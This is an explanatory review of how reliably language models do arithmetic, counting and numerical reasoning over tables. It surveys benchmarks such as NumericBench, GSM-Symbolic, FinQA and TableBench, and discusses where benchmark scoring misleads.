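| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
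| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

One would expect this if the network tracked the two-step dial accurately but made errors on the finer ones. Bolton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they haven't yet looked inside the models to check. The Gemma and Llama models showed no such effect, perhaps because they got so many products wrong that their errors were close to guesses. In the highest columns of the longest products, Qwen3.5-2B's errors were mostly off by one, which looks more like the carry problem in addition.

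Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so an analyst who checks a product by rough estimation would miss most of them.

Larger models also get worse at multiplication as the work increases. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measure the work by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36, this gives 4 × 4 = 16. They tested models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families on the same problems as text, images and speech. Accuracy fell sharply as this number rose and was often near zero above 100, the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models could read the numbers in all three formats more than 99% of the time, so the failures came from the calculation.

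### Mistakes that have explanations

Premise 2, that there is no reason behind a model's answer, is now too strong for addition. Someone can calculate the carry potential of a sum they have never seen and predict that Qwen3-4B is more likely to get it wrong if the potential is close to a whole number. They can also predict which wrong digit it will write, and in the tests on activations, changing the estimated carry changed the digit as expected. This counts as an explanation of the model's answer, even though the model didn't write the explanation itself.

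This explanation is rather limited, though, because it gives the chance of an error but not why one borderline carry failed and the next didn't. Researchers have sorted the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 into two types without looking inside the models, and 37% of GPT-5's mistakes fit neither. The explanation for addition also didn't carry over to multiplication, so researchers may have to start again for each new operation. Nor would it have helped with the analyst's growth figure of 13.0%, where the mistake was probably in the choice of denominator, not the division.

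### What written steps change

A model that writes out the school method no longer has to anticipate carries. For 147 + 255, it can write 7 + 5 = 12, then 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Each carry is already in the text when the model adds the next column, and no step is harder than adding three small numbers.

Sometimes a model can improve its answer just by rewriting the problem in a different format. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 repeat each problem with commas in the numbers before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start.

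Multiplication benefits in the same way. A model can split 47 × 36 into 40 × 36 = 1,440 and 7 × 36 = 252, and add them to get 1,692. Balter and colleagues found that two Qwen3-VL models gave a higher probability to text describing this method than to text describing column multiplication or rounding. But training the models further on worked examples of any one method made them less accurate.

The formula $(1-p)^n$ still applies when a model writes out its steps. Writing them out makes each step easier, which lowers $p$, but adds steps, which raises $n$. Suppose a model writes one line for each column of a 100-digit sum and gets one line in 10,000 wrong. It will get the whole sum right 99% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that writes only the answer and misses 1% of its 20 borderline carries. If it gets one line in 500 wrong, its accuracy also falls to 82%.

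## How reliable are strong models on easy numerical questions?

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. It was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. Yet in tests from the same year, strong models miscounted a row of identical letters and got 127 × 82 wrong.

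Both can be true partly because a research problem needs only one correct proof. Researchers can discard any number of failed attempts if they can recognise a correct one. A model that proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts has a 99.3% chance of proving it at least once in 500 independent attempts.

A financial filing works the other way round, because every figure has to be right. Suppose the analyst's model gets each figure right 99.5% of the time and the filing contains 200 figures. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

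$$0.995^{200}\approx 0.37$$

To have a 95% chance of producing a flawless filing, the model could make only about one error in 3,900 figures. Real errors often come in groups, since a model that misreads the units once may get twenty figures wrong. At the same average accuracy, this means that more filings are flawless but the flawed ones contain more errors.

Training probably contributes too. Developers reward models for solving hard problems with checkable answers, but a proof may involve little long multiplication or symbol counting, so a model can get much better at proofs without improving much at either.

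### Older tests and their critics

*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which tests whether models can recognise numbers in a string, do arithmetic, find values, compare them, summarise them and continue a sequence. One task asks how many numbers there are in a string like "effV2x98o7Lo", which has three (2, 98 and 7). GPT-4o answered correctly 18.2% of the time for strings of 50 characters and 4.2% for strings of 200, while people scored 100%. On questions such as which position in a list holds the smallest number, GPT-4o scored 30.6%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight options. No model reached 20% at continuing sequences, but the three undergraduates who supplied the human scores managed only 52.6%, so that task isn't really easy.

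The study included no reasoning models. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 survey that includes its own tests, Ni (2026) tested newer models on parts of NumericBench. On lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Gemini 3 about 66% to 69% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 33.9%. On plain arithmetic, the three scored between 71% and 84%. The arithmetic scores are not as bad as they look, because some of the questions are hard. A quarter are multiplications, and the longest numbers have six digits before the decimal point and three after it. A model that got every multiplication wrong and everything else right would score 75%.

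*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had memorised the patterns of school word problems. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates and changed the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and were usually lower than on the originals. Another test added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. He still has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

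Some of that variation is chance. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will usually score anywhere from 91% to 99% on a set of 100 questions. Critics also pointed out that the new numbers were often larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, although a model trained on word problems may have learned, as pupils do, that every detail in them matters.

In Ni's retest, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the problems with changed numbers and 94.3% on a harder version with an extra clause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% and 85.5%, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26.4% and 10.5%. GPT-4o had already scored about 95% on the first set in 2024, so I doubt that the Claude and Gemini scores reflect those models' ability. Claude's higher score on the harder version also suggests a problem with how the test extracted or graded answers. Ni didn't retest the problems with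 irrelevant details.

Another test uses a single question with varying numbers, such as "Alice has four brothers and one sister. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister, but many models said one. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina and colleagues reported that most models nearly always failed and that even the best, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were inconsistent. Sceptics called it a trick question. The researchers replied with control questions about the same kind of family, which models answered well, so the models could at least interpret the set-up. Later reasoning models mostly solve the original question, but it was famous by then, so this may partly reflect its presence in their training data.

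A test can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with numeracy. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025), five models scored at least 86% on basic arithmetic but did badly at the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 2, 4, 6 and 6, one solution is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. The game requires searching through many combinations, so a model can fail at it even if it is good at arithmetic.

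### Knowing a value and calculating with it

Ni divides numeracy into two abilities. "Representational grounding" is the ability to identify a number's value in any notation, so that a model treats 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as equal and ranks 9.11 below 9.9. "Procedural grounding" is the ability to carry out an operation correctly, including on numbers longer than most in the model's training data. A model might correctly rank 4,812 above 3,907 and still multiply them wrongly.

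To test this, Ni used *Number Cookbook*, a 2024 benchmark by Haotong Yang and colleagues. It has 17 basic tasks on integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, such as converting 3/4 to a decimal, finding the third digit of a number, and deciding which of two numbers is larger. Each task comes with shorter and longer numbers.

| Model | Correct, shorter numbers | Correct, longer numbers |
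|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

All the models did better at recognising values than at carrying out procedures, by about 19 percentage points on shorter numbers and 27 on longer ones. This is weak evidence that these are separate abilities, because a guess at which of two numbers is larger will be right half the time, whereas a guessed product is almost always wrong.

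Reasoning raised Gemini 3's score on longer numbers by 28.7 points for procedures and 9.3 points for values. The larger gain on procedures fits Ni's account, in which written steps help a model keep track of a calculation but don't change how it reads the numbers. However, values also had less room for improvement. The extra reasoning used 21 times as many tokens and made Gemini 3 slightly worse on shorter numbers.

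### The smallest problem a model gets wrong

An average can hide mistakes on very small problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes measuring the "zero-error horizon" instead. Let $T_n$ be the set of all problems up to size $n$, and $C$ the set that the model answers correctly. Then

$$\text{ZEH}=\max\{n \mid T_n\subseteq C\}$$

The horizon is therefore the largest size up to which the model makes no mistakes at all. Sato ran every problem in order of size until GPT-5.2 failed, without tools or written steps:

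| Task | Horizon | First failure | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | Both up to 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 4 characters | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Do the brackets balance? | 10 characters | A string of 11 brackets | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours for a network, with linked points in different colours | 4 points | A network of 5 points | 2 | 3 |

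The bracket mistake is particularly striking because an odd number of brackets can never balance. When Sato tried the question in ChatGPT in January 2026, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often got it wrong too.

The multiplication result is rather impressive. A horizon of 126 means GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. A model that made one mistake per 10,000 products, spread evenly, would have only about a 20% chance of doing this.

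Sato also compared horizons with averages for the Qwen2.5 models. The versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The larger model's 141 errors were concentrated among the larger numbers. If they had been spread evenly, the model would have had less than one chance in 100 billion of getting the first 1,764 products right. Ninety percent of the errors were off by a multiple of 10 up to 100, much like the slips people make in long multiplication.

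For someone deciding what to delegate, the horizon is more useful than the average, but it is fragile. One unlucky error on a small problem can reduce it from 100 to 9. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, different wordings of the same question gave horizons from 26 to 43. Sato recommends testing several wordings and using the lowest result, which seems sensible, though an untested wording could still give a lower one.

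### Counting identical letters

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) used an even simpler task. They asked 205 models how many letters were in a row of identical letters ("a, a, a, ..."). They started with one letter, added one at a time, and accepted only exact answers. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it is right more often than not. None of the models could run code, which would have made the task trivial.

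The median capacity was 50 letters, and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically stayed close to 100% and then collapsed over a short range. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted until 352 letters and Claude Fable 5 until 317. Here are some models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
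| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Newer models are not always better. Between the 2023 and 2026 releases, median capacity rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can accept grew about 80-fold.

Reasoning usually didn't help either. Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, the median change was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that this is because the letters are all the same. A person with a pencil can tick off each letter, but a model that writes "37 so far" has nothing in the text to show which "a" was the 37th. Copying the row while numbering the letters might get around this, but when Dai and Fan asked two models just to copy the row, both started making mistakes after a few hundred letters.

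Exactly how many items a model can count depends on the format. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Results can also differ by 20% to 30% between repeated tests of the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5 models do not support the setting that would minimise random variation, so Sato's horizons for GPT-5.2 might also vary between runs.

It's less clear how well counting predicts performance on other tasks. The first version of Dai and Fan's study, titled *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, tested 126 models, allowed an average error of up to 5%, and concluded that LLMs can't carry out even simple learned rules reliably. The more cautious revision finds that models with higher counting capacities tend to complete longer tasks in METR's tests, with a correlation of 0.74 after controlling for general ability. But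 the correlation is based on only 24 models, and Dai and Fan found it by screening 66 benchmarks. They say they haven't shown that a model needs to count well to do long tasks.

### Spotting a shortcut

People with good number sense use shortcuts for some calculations. To multiply 98 by 14, they might work out 100 × 14 and subtract 2 × 14 to get 1,372. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs do this. Its 4,800 problems cover eight kinds of shortcut and numbers of 2 to 16 digits, and each problem comes in versions with a strong shortcut, a weak one or none.

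On four-digit problems with a strong shortcut, models given ordinary step-by-step instructions used the shortcut in only 20% to 39% of their answers. When the prompt encouraged them to use number sense, they used the shortcut in 68% to 86%. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on eight-digit problems rose by 15 points, but the two smallest models gained nothing or got worse.

The models were much worse at judging when a shortcut would help. GPT-4o-mini classified every problem as having a shortcut, including those designed without one. When asked to invent a pair of problems, one with a shortcut and one without, the models produced pairs that met all six of the researchers' criteria only 2% to 24% of the time.

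Some of those judgements are debatable. For example, 47 × 40 supposedly has no shortcut, but many people would work out 47 × 4 = 188 and add a zero. All five models were also small or old by 2026 standards, so the study doesn't show that the strongest models have this weakness. The weakness matters mainly for tutoring, since a model can calculate correctly without using shortcuts.

### Do frontier models fail "routinely"?

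Ni writes that simple comparisons, additions of large integers, fractions and scientific notation "routinely produce incorrect results across frontier models". That is fair for long numbers when models don't write out their steps, as the carry and alignment errors in long sums also suggest, but it's too strong for short numbers. GPT-5.2 got nearly 16,000 products in a row right without writing out any steps, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved 92.5% of Number Cookbook's shorter problems.

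The newest evidence, from *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), covers easy questions more broadly. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the set should be harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. The five best models still got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

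When the models had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of five independent tries gets all five right about 86% of the time, so a small chance of error on each try can explain a large drop in consistency without any other hidden weakness. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

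Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. Tests of counting in pictures also suggest that models often fail before they start the arithmetic. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro could count up to about 150 dots with 80% accuracy, although the estimates are rough. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, managed only six.

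When Qwen3-VL-8B had to tag the objects it was counting, its total matched its number of tags 95% of the time. But it left out 47 of every 100 objects and placed 45 tags where there was nothing to count. Missed objects and stray tags can cancel out, so a correct total wouldn't show that the model had found the right objects. An analyst who gives a model a picture of a chart should check the values it read as well as the sum.

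## What do benchmarks of numerical reasoning over tables show?

Most of the analyst's figures come from tables. A model that receives a table as text can't misread a blurred digit, as it might in a picture, but it still has to work out what each number refers to. Here is a made-up example of the kind of table companies publish in their annual reports:

| $ in millions | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
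| Product revenue | 902.1 | 1,003.4 |
| Total revenue | 1,240.5 | 1,389.2 |

Before the model reads a table like this, software usually joins the rows end to end into one long string. A person can look straight up from 1,240.5 to "2023", but in the string five other entries come between them. The model has to infer the link from 1,240.5 being the first number in its row.

Suppose the analyst asks by what percentage total revenue grew. FinQA, a benchmark of questions about company reports, represents the solution to such a question as a short program:

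$$\text{subtract}(1389.2,\ 1240.5),\quad \text{divide}(\#0,\ 1240.5)$$

Here #0 stands for the result of the first step. The difference is 148.7, and dividing it by 1,240.5 gives 0.1199, or 12.0%. The model has to find two cells, choose the right base and divide correctly. A mistake at any of these points produces a believable growth rate:

| What the model does | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
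| Everything right | 148.7 / 1,240.5 | 12.0% |
| Reads the product revenue row | 101.3 / 902.1 | 11.2% |
| Divides by 2024 revenue | 148.7 / 1,389.2 | 10.7% |
| Makes a slip in the division | 148.7 / 1,240.5 | 12.9%, for example |

Running the calculation as code would prevent only the last of these mistakes. A model that doesn't apply the heading "$ in millions" may also report an increase of $148.70 rather than $148.70 million. The heading doesn't affect the growth rate, because the units cancel.

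*Beyond Linearization* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, on the same Wikipedia tables in several formats. GPT-5.3 then judged how often the model made structural errors, such as using the wrong row or adding up the wrong set of cells.

| Format | Correct answers | Structural errors |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 74.2% | 23.1% |
| Markdown | 75.5% | 21.6% |
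| LaTeX | 76.3% | 20.4% |
| HTML | 77.3% | 19.8% |
| Labelled cells (their method) | 80.1% | 14.4% |

In their own format, each cell appears with its row and column, as in (row 2, 2023, 1,240.5). The method also moves the most relevant cells to the front, but it still scored 79.5% without that step. Position matters more for other methods. RoT, which has the model go through a table row by row, lost 6.2% of its original accuracy when Wang and colleagues shuffled rows and columns. They did not shuffle tables where the answer depended on the order.

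### The main benchmarks

Benchmarks differ in where their tables come from and in what counts as a correct answer. For the newest one below, *ReasonTabQA*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted tables as large and messy as those that companies use.

| Benchmark | Source of tables | Size | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions (2015) | Wikipedia | 4,344 test questions | Answer a question | Text must match the reference answer |
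| TabFact (2020) | Wikipedia | 2,024 statements in the test set used below | Decide if a statement is true | Share correct |
| FinQA (2021) | Company reports | 1,147 test questions | Calculate from tables and text | Number or program must match |
| TAT-QA (2021) | Company reports | 16,552 questions | Find or calculate a value from tables and text | Value and scale (such as millions) must match |
| TableBench (2024) | Largely financial reports and competitions | 886 questions | Check facts, calculate, analyse data | Depends on the task |
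| ReasonTabQA (2026) | Public data and industry reports | 5,523 questions on 1,932 tables | Answer questions in English or Chinese | Strict match |

Pan and colleagues also list MMTU, a broader collection from 2025 with 61,763 tables.

FinQA has two scoring rules, and a model's result can depend on which one is applied. Execution accuracy checks only the final number, while program accuracy requires the same operations on the same numbers as the reference solution. The analyst's model could divide 1,389.2 by 1,240.5 and subtract 1, which also gives 12.0%, and still fail on program accuracy.

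*Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (Maurya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes three scoring rules for TableBench. Fact-checking answers have to match exactly. Answers about correlations, trends and statistics can be off by up to 10%. For other data analysis, the score measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. If the 10% rule applied to the growth question, 11.2% and 12.9% would both pass, even though one comes from the wrong row and the other from a bad division.

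A TabFact score also needs a different reading, because a model that guesses will get about half the statements right.

### Changing the numbers

An overall score doesn't show which skill a model lacks, or whether it used the numbers at all. *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, by Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2023), is the first broad study of this problem for tables. They sorted numerical skills into four levels, each building on the ones before. One of their examples is a table about the 2003 film *Hulk*, which ran for 138 minutes, cost $137 million and took $245.4 million at the box office.

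| Level | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Number words, dates, percentages, negative numbers | "Two hours" means the same as "2 hours" |
| Number sense | Units, comparisons, ranges, rounding | 138 minutes is longer than 120 minutes |
| Manipulation | Sorting, simple arithmetic | 245.4 − 137 = 108.4 |
| Complex reasoning | Word problems with several steps | Combining values from a table to answer a word problem |

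The models had to decide whether a statement followed from a table or contradicted it. Akhtar and colleagues then altered the statements. Some changes, such as writing "two" as "2", kept the meaning and therefore the right answer. Others flipped the right answer. For example, the statement "Hulk brought in $108.4 million profit" is true, but changing the figure to $120.9 million makes it false. They also swapped cells in the table so that the right answer flipped while the statement stayed the same.

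They tested ten models, including seven that they had trained on the original statements. Here are some results for rewriting numbers as words or digits, given as relative changes, so a fall from 80% to 40% would count as −50%.

| Model | Same meaning | Right answer flipped |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAS, trained for tables | −0.3% | −38.9% |
| DeBERTa, trained for this task | −1.8% | +4.1% |
| GPT-3.5, with two examples | −0.5% | −37.8% |
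| Flan-T5, with two examples | +1.3% | −78.4% |
| Flan-T5, no examples | −8.8% | +33.4% |

A model that compared each statement with the table should do about equally well in both columns. A change of notation hardly affected TAPAS and GPT-3.5, but they often kept their old answer when the number became wrong. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that models often rely on dataset artefacts, which are accidental patterns that predict the label. For example, when "−3" became "minus 3", the accuracy of NT5, a model adapted for numerical reasoning, fell by 94.5%. It may have learned to associate the minus sign itself with one of the two labels.

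Large gains can be just as suspicious. Flan-T5, when given no examples, improved by 265% on arithmetic. A model that nearly always answers "contradicts" would do badly on true statements and very well on false versions of them. Its accuracy could rise from 25% to 91%, about the same relative gain, without it doing any arithmetic.

No model did well on every skill, and models built specially for numbers or tables were not consistently better than the others. LUNA reads every number as a single token, but its accuracy still fell by 86.8% when a range replaced an exact value. These results are weak evidence about models from 2026, and measuring relative change can make a model with low initial accuracy look robust. The more lasting contribution is the method of changing a number and checking whether the answer changes when it should.

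Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, applied this method to newer models. Their evidence is prose from fact-checking sites, not tables, so the models do not have to find the right row and column. They started with 260 claims that the evidence supported, altered the numbers in them and checked whether each model rejected the altered claims. The models saw no worked examples.

| Change to a true claim | Right verdict | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extended reasoning | Llama 3.3-70B |
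|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 76.2% | 82.7% | 87.3% |
| Number raised by 10% and spelled out | False | 86.4% | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| Random number with as many digits | False | 89.2% | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | False | 33.3% | 54.9% | 62.8% |
| Digits replaced with "#" | False | 19.7% | 25.8% | 10.8% |

The last two rows may not show a serious weakness. The models often treated the minus sign as a typing error and filled in the hidden digits from the evidence. Many people would read the claims the same way, and a claim with a hidden number is arguably unverifiable rather than false. The minus-sign test also used only 51 claims.

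The 10% change is a better test of what an analyst needs. GPT-5 rejected 86% of these false claims, but it also rejected 24% of the true ones, so part of its apparent strength is a general tendency to answer "false". Aarnes and Setty found a similar trade-off when they added examples of altered claims to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning then rejected 88.2% of the minus-sign claims, up from 58.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 71.5% to 63.1%. The examples seem to have made it stricter about numbers in general.

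### When the scoring misleads

Even a good set of questions can give a misleading score. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) compares several ways of marking answers. Two common automatic measures are SacreBLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare meanings.

Across 350 responses, half meant to be right and half wrong, the two groups' scores overlapped too much to tell them apart with either BERTScore or SacreBLEU. For a question about the population of a Canadian city, the right answer was 1,375. A response with that number got a BERTScore of 0.83, and one that said 45,000 got 0.81. For a question about how long Germany's football team had existed in 1999, the reference answer was "since 1908". A correct response of 91 years scored 0.5 on SacreBLEU, while an incorrect response of 25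 years scored 1.0.

Multiple choice has the opposite problem, because the right answer is already in the prompt. On the growth question, a model could choose correctly from 12.0%, 31%, 54% and 80% with only a rough estimate.

Wolff and Hulsebos therefore had another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compare each free response with the reference answer. It accepted 95.8% of the correct responses and rejected 99.2% of the incorrect ones. On tables of about 8,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored about 30 percentage points lower on averages and 60 points lower on subtraction with this method than with multiple choice.

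They also compared tasks and table sizes. Here are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from July 2024:

| Task | Tables of 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 69.5% | 68.7% | 64.0% |
| Count | 57.1% | 49.8% | 32.2% |
| Add up | 37.8% | 35.9% | 14.8% |
| Average | 39.9% | 32.8% | 15.2% |

Adding up many values got harder as the tables grew, but looking up one value hardly did. A model gets a sum wrong if it misses a single relevant row, and larger tables usually have more relevant rows.

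The absolute scores may be somewhat too low. The prompt still included the instruction to "evaluate each option", which makes sense only for multiple choice. All five models also did worse at looking up values in tables of 1,000 tokens than in tables of 2,000, which is hard to explain unless something was wrong with the smallest tables or their questions. The other four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how larger models would do.

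### The same problem as text and as a table

In *TabularMath*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) converted school word problems from GSM8K into tables to find out how much difficulty the table itself adds. In one problem, Judy teaches five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students who each pay $15, so she earns (25 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425 a week. In the table version, these numbers are in Judy's row, among other teachers' rows and irrelevant columns such as heart rate and body weight.

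| Model | As text | 41 cells on average | 82 cells | 162 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4 | 94.5% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.5% | 77.9% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 95.5% | 53.7% | 30.4% | 14.6% |

Qwen-Math-7B was slightly better than GPT-4 at the text problems and far worse at the tables, so skill at calculation doesn't automatically carry over to tables. The most common mistake was using the wrong value from the table.

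The models could usually find a value when the question named it. When Tian and colleagues asked only for single values, such as how many eggs Janet's ducks lay each day, accuracy was about 20 points higher on average than on the full problems. The models seem to have trouble working out which values to look for while also solving the problem. An analyst may therefore get better results by specifying "take total revenue for 2023 and 2024" than by just asking about growth.

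Part of the drop may come from memorisation, the concern that led to GSM-Symbolic. Moving the numbers into a table changes the familiar wording, which could lower scores even if tables were no harder to read than prose.

The best format isn't settled either. Tian and colleagues found that JSON consistently beat Markdown, but in Wang's test JSON did slightly worse. The two teams used different models and questions, so neither result is a safe guide to how the formats would compare with other models or questions.

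### Where scores stood in 2026

In *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight reasoning model from 2025, on four of the main benchmarks. It scored 90.5% on TabFact, 84.1% on WikiTableQuestions, 67.7% on FinQA and 54.9% on TableBench. Wang's method used labelled cells and reached 94.4% on TabFact with Llama 3.3-70B.

TableBench scores vary widely by type of task. Maurya and colleagues tested 17 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The best was Qwen3-8B, using a prompt that made it plan, calculate and check in turn. It scored 85.4% on fact checking, 64.5% on numerical reasoning and 26.6% on data analysis. The data analysis score isn't comparable with the others because it partly measures overlap in wording. The fact-checking score comes from only 96 questions, so chance could easily move it by several points.

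The prompt also affected scores greatly. Qwen3-8B's score for numerical reasoning ranged from 49.4% to 64.5% across eight prompts. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored from 3.1% to 61.5% on fact checking. Its lowest scores probably reflect trouble following the instructions or the answer format.

Realistic business tables were still difficult for stronger models. The best of the 29 models tested on ReasonTabQA, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 67.6%. More than a quarter of the benchmark involves several tables or sheets, and about a third has complex structures such as nested headings.

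The most striking claim of the year came in April from Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning*. They reported that a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 780 FinQA questions that need only a table. Their training method, called TaNOS, works like this:

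1. Software picks cells and operations at random from a real company table and calculates the answer.
2. A language model turns the calculation into a question, so the answer is correct by construction.
3. The software replaces headings with arbitrary words, so that "revenue" might become "burger".
4. The small model trains on these questions and then on FinQA itself.

During training and testing, the model also receives an "operation sketch", a hint that gives the formula without the years. For the growth question it would be (total revenue − total revenue) / total revenue. Cho and colleagues gave the same hints to the commercial models, but they also tested every model without them:

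| Model | With the hint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with TaNOS | 85.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training on FinQA | 76.2% | 75.3% |

The winning model comes last by a wide margin without the hint. The hint rules out one of the mistakes in the growth example because it names the right row. Cho and colleagues argue that people who ask such questions usually know the formula they want. They often do, but they may not phrase it as the software does. When GPT-5 reworded the hints, the accuracy of a similar 8-billion-parameter TaNOS model fell from 85.4% to 79.0%, close to GPT-5's score with the original hints.

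The small model had another advantage because it writes a program for software to execute, whereas a model that answers directly also has to get the arithmetic right.

More surprisingly, the last row shows that a small model with ordinary training on FinQA slightly outscored all three commercial models even without a hint, although it beat Claude by only ten questions. It was trained on 3,944 questions from the same source, so it may have learned FinQA's conventions as well as how to read tables. This kind of skill may not transfer well to other benchmarks. Another model trained on FinQA reached 68.7% program accuracy there but only 43.7% on MultiHiertt, another benchmark that draws on financial filings. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower score to shortcuts that link certain headings to certain operations, much like the artefacts Akhtar found three years earlier.

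### What a score near 90% means

A benchmark score compares a model's answers with reference answers, and some of those are wrong or disputable. Suppose a share $e$ of the reference answers is wrong and a model never happens to make the same mistakes. If its true accuracy is $a$, its score will be

$$s=a(1-e)$$

If 5% of the references are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a score of 85.5% means a true accuracy of 90% (85.5 / 95). This formula is too generous to a model trained on the same benchmark, because the model may have learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes, which are scored as correct.

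Human scores give a rough idea of how much models can still improve. When Chen and colleagues built FinQA in 2021, financial experts matched its reference numbers only about 91% of the time on a sample of questions. On TabFact, people scored about 92%, below the 94.4% that Wang and colleagues report for Llama. Some of the human errors must be carelessness, but others probably come from unclear questions or wrong reference answers. Once a model scores higher than people do, a few extra points may reflect how well it predicts the annotators' choices more than how well it reads tables.

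Wolff and Hulsebos found unclear questions in TQA-Bench, the benchmark they adapted. One was "Where is the 16S21E21G001S?" The code refers to a station, and either its county or its coordinates would be a reasonable answer, so they rewrote the question to ask for the county.

Rounding and formatting cause similar problems. The answer to the growth question could be written as 12%, 12.0%, 0.12 or 0.1199, and a strict text match would accept only one of them. Cho and colleagues adjust for such differences before marking. A lenient judge also makes mistakes. At the error rates Wolff and Hulsebos measured for their judge, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly would score about 86%.

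A score can also be too high because a model has seen the tables before. WikiTableQuestions and TabFact use Wikipedia tables, which most large models have probably read in training. A model that remembers how much *Hulk* earned can answer without looking at the table. In the FinQA results, the small model may have practised on some of the test tables, though with different questions. TaNOS generates its practice questions from the filings of S&P 500 companies between 1983 and 2023, and FinQA also draws on such filings.

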